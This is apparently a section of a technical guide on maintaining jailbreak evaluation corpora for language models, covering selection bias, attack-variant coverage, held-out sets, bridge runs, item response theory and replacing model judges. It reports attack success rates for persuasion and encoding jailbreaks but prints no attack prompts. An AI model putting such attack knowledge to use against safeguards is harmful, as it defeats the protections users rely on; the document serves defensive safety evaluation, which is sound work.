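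The remaining 140 prompts belong to eight attack families, with 45, 35, 20, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 prompts. The developer draws 20 at random from each of the two largest families and keeps all the others, which leaves 100. Without this sampling, the two largest families would make up more than half of the new prompts.

Of the final 100 prompts, 55 were confirmed to make Model B fail, and 45 come from the testers who hadn't tried them on any model.

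### How selection makes the next model look better

The 55 confirmed failures would distort a comparison between Models B and C. Suppose the two models are equally safe, and each has a 5% chance of failing on any of 1,000 candidates. The developer tries every candidate once on Model B and keeps the 50 that fail. Model B's failure rate on those responses is 100%. Model C fails on two or three of the 50, or about 5%, so nearly all the failures appear to be fixed.

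A significance test doesn't help, because it would count 47 or 48 repaired failures and no new ones. The error can also hide a regression. If Model C's true failure rate were 10%, twice Model B's, it would still fail on only about five of the 50 prompts.

In this example, Model B's 50 failures happened by chance, and running the prompts on it again would show that its failure rate is also about 5%. Rerunning the prompts doesn't solve the problem when the two models have different weak points. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 candidates always break Model B and never Model C, and another 50 do the reverse. The models are equally vulnerable, but a test using only the 50 prompts that broke Model B would give it a 100% failure rate and Model C a 0% rate. A real set of saved failures probably contains some prompts that worked by chance and others that fit one model's weak points.

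Phang, Chen and colleagues found this bias in tests of language understanding (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). They used each of 18 models to filter out questions that were easy for that model, then ranked all 18 on the questions that remained. All but the weakest models fell several places when they served as the filter, and none rose. The filters also kept a disproportionate share of the questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on the most ambiguous questions.

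The MLCommons results may show the same effect. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 requests on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely. They ranked these by how many systems answered safely and took the top 75 for each of 11 hazards. Two reviewers then chose 24 per hazard. Each of the 264 chosen requests had drawn unsafe answers from at least 2 of the 12 systems, or at least 16.7%. When the eight models in the benchmark answered the same requests without an attack, 11.08% of responses were unsafe. The eight models may be safer than the 12 systems, but some of the original unsafe answers may also have been chance results or judging errors.

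### Reducing the selection error

The developer can select prompts with a panel of models that includes neither Model B nor Model C, for example by keeping candidates that jailbreak at least two of five other models. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Jailbreak Distillation was biased against the model families used to build it. Removing the Llama models from the development panel lowered the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing Gemma lowered the rate against Gemma 2 27B from 90.2% to 88.6%.

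These changes are small, but all four models in this test did better when their relatives were removed from the panel. For an unusually robust version of Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 7.0% to 5.6%, a relative drop of a fifth. The bias may therefore not be negligible for a model that rarely fails.

Keeping a tested model out of the selection process requires careful records. MLCommons prohibits testing models that helped create its attacks, but after the v1.0 run the team found that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models under test. That attack contributes only about an eleventh of the model's results under attack, and the team calculated that removing it wouldn't change the model's grade. For the next version, the team plans to compare exact checkpoints (saved versions of a model) instead of the names hosting services use for them.

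Phang and colleagues also found that every model they used as a filter favored ambiguous questions, so a panel doesn't prevent this problem. People still have to check what each request asks for.

The developer should also discard the responses that led it to admit a prompt and score both models on new responses. This removes the effect of luck, but the prompts will still be fitted to Model B's weak points.

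The 45 prompts that the developer admitted without regard to outcome avoid both problems. Model B will probably refuse most of them, so they reveal fewer failures per prompt, and a run with no failures would show only that the failure rate is below 6.4%. But they allow a fair comparison between Models B and C, so the developer should report them separately from the 55 confirmed failures.

### Deciding which variants add information

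An attack template often has many variants, and admitting them all would fill the corpus with near-copies. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose reporting union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. They tested 100 HarmBench requests on small open-weight models. On Mistral 7B, the best of three persuasion styles succeeded on 69% of the requests after three rounds of revision, and the three styles together covered 88%. For an encoding attack with 36 settings, the best setting succeeded on 81% and all the settings together covered 100%.

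The developer can use the same measure to choose variants, starting with the one that breaks the most requests. The developer then keeps adding the variant that breaks the most of the remaining requests, and stops when no variant breaks any of the rest. Many variants will add nothing. On two of the three models in the encoding experiment, 24 of the 36 settings didn't break any requests.

Union coverage can exaggerate the value of variants because each one is also another try. In Maple, Kumar and Tapwal's tests, after one round on Mistral 7B, the three persuasion styles broke 24%, 19% and 17% of the requests separately and 48% together. Three independent tries with those success rates would break about 49%, so extra tries alone could explain the gain. Repeating one style might have broken fewer requests, if it kept succeeding on the same ones, but they didn't run the control needed to show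 that.

The developer should therefore compare a new variant with extra tries of the best existing one. Suppose the best variant breaks 12 of 40 requests with ten tries each and 14 with twenty. If ten tries of the best variant and ten of a new one together break 18 requests, the new variant adds four beyond the effect of extra tries and is worth admitting. If together they break only 14, the new variant adds no more than extra tries would. The developer should make this comparison on the panel, because choosing variants by their success on Model B would bring back the selection error.

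### Regression, held-out and exploratory sets

The developer puts all 55 confirmed failures in the regression set because the safety team has to see them to fix them, and keeping a known jailbreak secret to preserve a test would leave users exposed. The developer randomly assigns 15 of the other 45 prompts to the regression set and 30 to the held-out set. The exploratory set gets the 30 reported failures that the developer couldn't reproduce and the 15 candidates that the judge couldn't handle.

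| Set | Who may see the prompts | When the developer runs it | When a prompt leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | The evaluation and safety teams | After every change | When the developer retires it |
| Held-out | A few evaluators; everyone else sees only totals | Once for each planned release | When the safety team sees it or it enters training data |
| Exploratory | The red team and evaluators | Whenever they are investigating a new attack | When the failure is reproducible and the judge works, or when the developer abandons it |

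Prompts that leave the held-out set move to the regression set and never return. If Model C fails on a held-out prompt, for example, the safety team needs to read the prompt, so the developer moves it to the regression set and has someone write a replacement. Exploratory prompts also move to the regression set once they are ready. Until then, their results shouldn't affect a release unless a person confirms a severe failure.

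A developer can compromise a held-out set even if it sees only the total scores. If it tests ten versions of Model C and releases the one with the best held-out score, it has tuned the model to those prompts even though nobody in training has read them. The evaluators should therefore log every use of the set. They should also run it only on models whose data retention they control. MLCommons limited version 1.0 to open-weight models partly for this reason.

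Outside auditors may need access too. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and the judge's error rates but shows the attack prompts only to authorized reviewers. This protects the prompts only partly, because the 264 underlying requests come from a public practice set, and models may have trained on them. MLCommons plans to take future requests from its private set.

The developer should retire a prompt if the policy no longer forbids the request, or if the prompt is defective or duplicates another. A prompt that every recent model passes can stay because it may still catch an old failure that returns, but the developer can run it less often to save money.

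Retiring prompts can introduce the same bias as admitting them. If someone removes prompts as unfair after seeing Model C fail on them, Model C will look safer than it is. Reviewers should decide whether to retire a prompt without knowing which models fail on it. The developer should archive each retired prompt with its past results and the reason for removing it.

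## Keeping results comparable after the corpus changes

The developer has now added 100 prompts to its original 400. Model B fails on 4 of the old prompts and 8 of the new ones, which is 12 of 500, or 2.4%. The stored result for Model A is 0%. These rates aren't comparable because Model A has never been tested on the new prompts, but on a chart the difference would look like a serious loss of safety.

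### The bridge run

To make the results comparable, the developer needs a bridge run of the old model on the new corpus, with the same judge and settings. Model A fails on 12 of the 100 new prompts.

| Model | Old prompts | New prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 of 400 (0%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 12 of 500 (2.4%) |
| Model B | 4 of 400 (1%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 12 of 500 (2.4%) |

The apparent rise from 0% to 2.4% came entirely from the new prompts. Model B did worse than Model A on the old prompts and better on the new ones. These differences cancel out in the totals, so equal totals don't mean that nothing has changed.

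Either difference could be due to chance. The paired test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0625 for the four new failures on the old prompts. The evidence for an improvement on the new prompts is no stronger. The p-value there is lowest, also 0.0625, if Model B's 8 failures all fall on prompts that Model A also failed, since Model B then fixed four failures and added none. If the two models failed on entirely different prompts, the p-value is 0.25.

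Resampling has already confirmed one regression on the role-play prompt, and the developer should resample the new prompts in the same way. The selection error can't explain why Model B did better than Model A on the new prompts. The developer added 55 of the 100 because they had jailbroken Model B, which should make Model B look worse.

The bridge run should also include the 400 old prompts, in case something other than the model has changed since the stored run. Model A's pooled record is 4 failures in 2,000 responses. If it now failed on 4 of 400, the developer should check the software, settings and judge before comparing anything, because such a result would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

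If another company hosts Model A, the developer also has to check that the service still runs the same model under that name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They sent 500 selected prompts to 16 hosted models a second time and matched the results with stored ones. The method identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. It needs prompts on which models differ. The old corpus would be a poor choice because Models A and B got the same label on 396 of its 400 prompts.

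### How Anthropic and OpenAI handle earlier scores

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why older models need to be rerun when the prompt set changes. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic added Hindi versions of all its single-message prompts and a new category on high-yield explosives, then reported results for both models on the enlarged set. Opus 4.5 scored 99.69%, down from 99.78% at launch, and Opus 4.6 scored 99.64%. Comparing Opus 4.6 with the launch figure would show a drop of 0.14 percentage points, but on the same prompts the drop is 0.05 points, which is within the margins of error. Anthropic notes under the tables that earlier models' results differ from those in previous cards because of the new prompts and languages.

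The Hindi prompts didn't lower Opus 4.5's score. The model did better in Hindi than in any other language, and without Hindi its average would be 99.67%. The explosives prompts are a more likely cause, but Anthropic includes their results only in the total, so an outsider can't tell how either model did on the original prompts alone, or whether opposite changes canceled out as they did for Models A and B.

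The new explosives category also affects comparisons between Anthropic's own test sets. Opus 4.6 refused fewer harmless requests on the harder synthetic set than on the main one. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the harder set had no explosives prompts, which the model treats more cautiously than other topics.

Five months later, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 96.34%. Opus 4.6 had scored 99.64%, so the reported failure rate rose tenfold, from 0.36% to 3.66%. The tests had also changed again, through what Anthropic calls only "routine evaluation updates", and no model appears in both tables, so we can't tell from the two cards alone how much of the rise came from the models. The comparison with Opus 4.8 in the Opus 5 table is much more reliable, because Anthropic presents both models' results under the current tests.

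In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises readers not to treat scores from earlier system cards as directly comparable unless they appear in the current table, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The table's figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, so an old model's score may change because OpenAI has updated the model. To compare Model B with Model A as first released, a developer must keep Model A's original snapshot.

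### Reporting across corpus versions

The safest report gives results for the old and new prompts separately, as in the table for Models A and B. This requires no assumptions and lets a reader see both changes. But after ten expansions the report would have eleven parts, many with too few prompts to show anything. Grouping prompts by attack family instead of by the date they joined the corpus keeps the number of parts manageable.

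Someone will still want a single number. The raw total is a poor choice because it depends on how many prompts of each kind the developer happened to write. Fixed weights avoid this. The developer gives each attack family a weight, w, with all the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies it by the failure rate in that family, r:

weighted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Suppose, for simplicity, that the old prompts form one family with a weight of 0.8 and the new prompts form another with a weight of 0.2. Both models have a weighted failure rate of 2.4%. If the developer adds 300 more prompts of the new kind and Model B still fails on 8% of them, its raw failure rate rises to 4.5% (36 of 800), but its weighted rate stays at 2.4%.

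Which model looks safer can depend on the weights. Model A's rate is 1.2% and Model B's is 1.7% when the new prompts have a weight of 0.1, but the rates are 6% and 4.5% when that weight is 0.5. The developer should choose the weights before seeing the results, based on a factor such as how easily attackers can find and use each kind of jailbreak, and publish them with the score.

Small families also make a weighted score unstable. The 100 new prompts belong to eight attack families, and the smallest has 4 prompts. If all eight had equal weight, one failure in the smallest family would move the weighted rate for the new prompts by 3.1 percentage points and the raw rate by 1 point. The developer can merge such families or collect more prompts before giving them much weight.

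Adding a new family reduces the weight of the others, which creates a new version of the score. The clearest approach is then to start a second line on the chart with the bridge results for Models A and B, and to continue the old line for a few releases so that readers can see both.

Neither multiplying the old rates by a constant nor adding one makes them match the new rates for both models here. No factor turns Model A's 0% into 2.4%. Adding 2.4 points would fit Model A but would turn Model B's old rate of 1% into 3.4%, when its measured rate on the new corpus is 2.4%.

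The bridge runs in *AIR-BENCH Live* show how much such a shift can vary. Naphade used the same judge for the old and rewritten prompts. Scores fell by 0.06 on average, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.03. Kimi K2 scored higher than Grok 4.3 on the old prompts (0.81 to 0.74) but lower on the new ones (0.62 to 0.72). Subtracting 0.06 from every old score would have kept Kimi K2 ahead.

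The average fall is a little misleading because it includes the two models whose providers' filters blocked every new prompt. Those two scored 1.00 on both sets, and without them the average fall is 0.07. The comparison also appears to include the 21 new risk categories, so some of the fall may come from new subjects rather than harder wording.

### Linking results through shared prompts

Item response theory offers a way to compare models that answered different prompts. Exam boards use it to compare students who sat different versions of a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, using a version with two parameters for each prompt:

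P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability to respond safely, and b is the prompt's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. The prompt's discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. When a is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above b responds safely 88% of the time, and a model two units above b does so 98% of the time.

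To link two versions of a corpus, the developer estimates a and b for the old prompts from many models' results. It then keeps those values fixed and runs some models on both old and new prompts to place the new prompts on the same scale. After that, it can estimate θ for any model from whichever prompts that model answered, and use the formula to predict its failures on the rest.

This requires strong assumptions:

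- A single number, θ, describes how safe a model is on every prompt in the corpus.
- Once θ is known, a model's result on one prompt says nothing more about its result on another.
- Each prompt has the same difficulty and discrimination for every model.

Jailbreak corpora can easily violate all three assumptions. Prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together, even among models with the same ability (θ). If a later model has trained on the prompts shared by both versions of the corpus, those prompts will be easier for it than for earlier models. The method will then overestimate the later model's ability and predict too few failures on the new prompts.

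The assumption of a single ability is the most doubtful. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to explain 134 models' results with one factor, it fitted poorly and accounted for only 47% of the variation. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77%. A corpus that contains only jailbreaks may be more uniform, since their benchmarks also covered truthfulness and over-refusal. But because a higher θ raises the chance of a safe response on every prompt, the formula can't represent a model that is truly worse than another on the old prompts and better on the new ones. Applied to Models A and B, the method would combine the two opposite changes into one number, as the 2.4% total did.

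Prompts that no model fails are also a problem, because they provide little information about a model's ability. A prompt's information is a²P(1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the chance of a safe response. When a is 1, this is 0.25 for a prompt that the model fails half the time and about 0.01 for one that it fails 1% of the time, so the developer would need about 25 of the second kind to learn as much as from one of the first.

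If no model ever fails a prompt, its difficulty has no finite estimate, because a lower value always fits slightly better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such prompts, along with those that every model failed. Most of the developer's 400 shared prompts would be useless for the same reason, so the link between the old and new corpus would depend on the few that some models fail.

The developer also needs far more models than the two in the example. Even with a large group, the estimates can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half at random and picked the 25 most discriminating HarmBench prompts from one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions about plausible parameter values raised this to 76%. A bridge run is simpler and more reliable for a developer that can still run the old model.

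### When the old model is no longer available

Without a bridge run, the developer knows only that Model A failed on none of the old prompts. It might fail on any number of the new ones, so its failure rate on the full corpus could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The developer therefore can't tell whether Model B's 2.4% is better or worse than Model A's rate.

The developer can still compare the models on the 400 old prompts if the settings match and the same judge labels both sets of responses. It can also report Model B's 8 failures on the new prompts as a starting point for later versions. But it can no longer claim that resistance to the new attacks has improved or declined since Model A, or that Model B is as safe as Model A on the full corpus.

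If the developer still has another version from Model A's pretraining run, that version's result on the new prompts is weaker evidence but still a reasonable guide to how Model A might have done. Chang and colleagues found that failure rates matched very closely between models from the same pretraining run and less closely between models from different runs. The developer should report the result as an estimate and name the model it tested. Results derived from item response theory should also be labeled as estimates.

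The developer can't run a model on prompts that nobody has written yet, so the only complete solution is to archive the model itself. A company that rents a model usually can't archive it. Before the provider withdraws the model, the company should run the model several times on every prompt it has, including exploratory ones that it may add to the corpus later.

### Replacing the judge

A new judge can change the failure rate even when every response stays the same, and it can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which attack success was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT.

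This is easier to fix than a missing model because the new judge can label old responses that the developer has stored. Suppose the old judge found 12 failures each for Models A and B. The new judge labels the same 1,000 responses, flags those 24 failures again, and flags 12 more. People then read all 36 flagged responses.

| Model | Old judge | New judge | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
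| Model A | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| Model B | 12 | 21 | 20 |

If the developer had used the new judge only on Model B, it would have compared 21 failures with the stored 12 and exaggerated the difference. Keeping the old judge for both models would have shown no difference. The old judge missed more of Model B's failures than of Model A's, so no single conversion factor could correct its results. The developer should rerun the paired test on the confirmed labels. For the next few releases, it should also report both judges' results so readers can see how the new series relates to the old one.

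The reviewers also have to check some of the 964 responses that both judges passed. As in the baseline audit, they start with the responses that aren't plain refusals.

This check is still needed when two judges agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. It attributes this partly to jailbreaks, which can produce distorted text unlike the harmful responses that judges learned to recognize. Two judges could easily make the same mistake on such text.

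A newer judge can be more lenient or less reliable than the version it replaces. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a specific and sensible explanation for each one, so someone who read only the explanations would have missed the fault.

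Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge version with about 200 calls before using it. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient overall, they recommend adjusting its scores. If it ranks the items differently, they recommend scoring everything again, and if it no longer separates good items from bad ones, they recommend not using it. The developer should also run the old judge twice on the same items to measure its normal variation. In their study, changing versions altered which proposals reached the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same version did.

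Their study used numerical scores rather than safety labels, so the thresholds don't carry over directly. One rule is to reject a judge that gives more than half the items the same score. A correct judge would fail that rule on Model A's responses, because nearly all of them should get the same label. The developer's test set therefore needs refusals, borderline answers and many known failures. The developer can take the failures from the positive control and from confirmed jailbreaks.

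Human-labeled responses are also useful after the replacement, because a hosted judge can change without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a method that regularly sends such responses to the judge. If the judge's labels start to differ from the human labels, the judge has probably changed. If the judge's labels stay the same while the failure rate on new responses rises, the tested model is the more likely cause. The human labels need updating when the safety policy changes, because otherwise disagreements caused by the new policy will look like a fault in the judge.

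Relabeling works only if the developer stored everything the new judge needs. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents, replayed all 14,584 of its stored judge calls with a second judge. In some agent tests, the scoring software had stopped at the first message the original judge labeled a refusal, so it stored no judge prompts for later messages. The second judge therefore couldn't overturn those verdicts, even if the agent had gone on to do something harmful. This affected only four samples, but it could affect many more in a test that stops each conversation at the first refusal.

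Both judges also have to score the same responses. Nguyen and colleagues make this point, but their own comparison didn't fully meet that requirement. When an attack produced several responses to one request, their keyword rule counted a success if any of them passed, while their fine-tuned classifier scored only one, which another model had selected. That selection may account for some of the difference between the two results.

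If the corpus and the judge both need to change, the developer should replace the judge first and relabel the stored responses to the 400 old prompts. It can then add the new prompts, run both models on them, and label the responses with the new judge. If it made both changes at once and labeled only Model B's responses, it couldn't tell whether a higher failure rate came from the model, the prompts or the judge.
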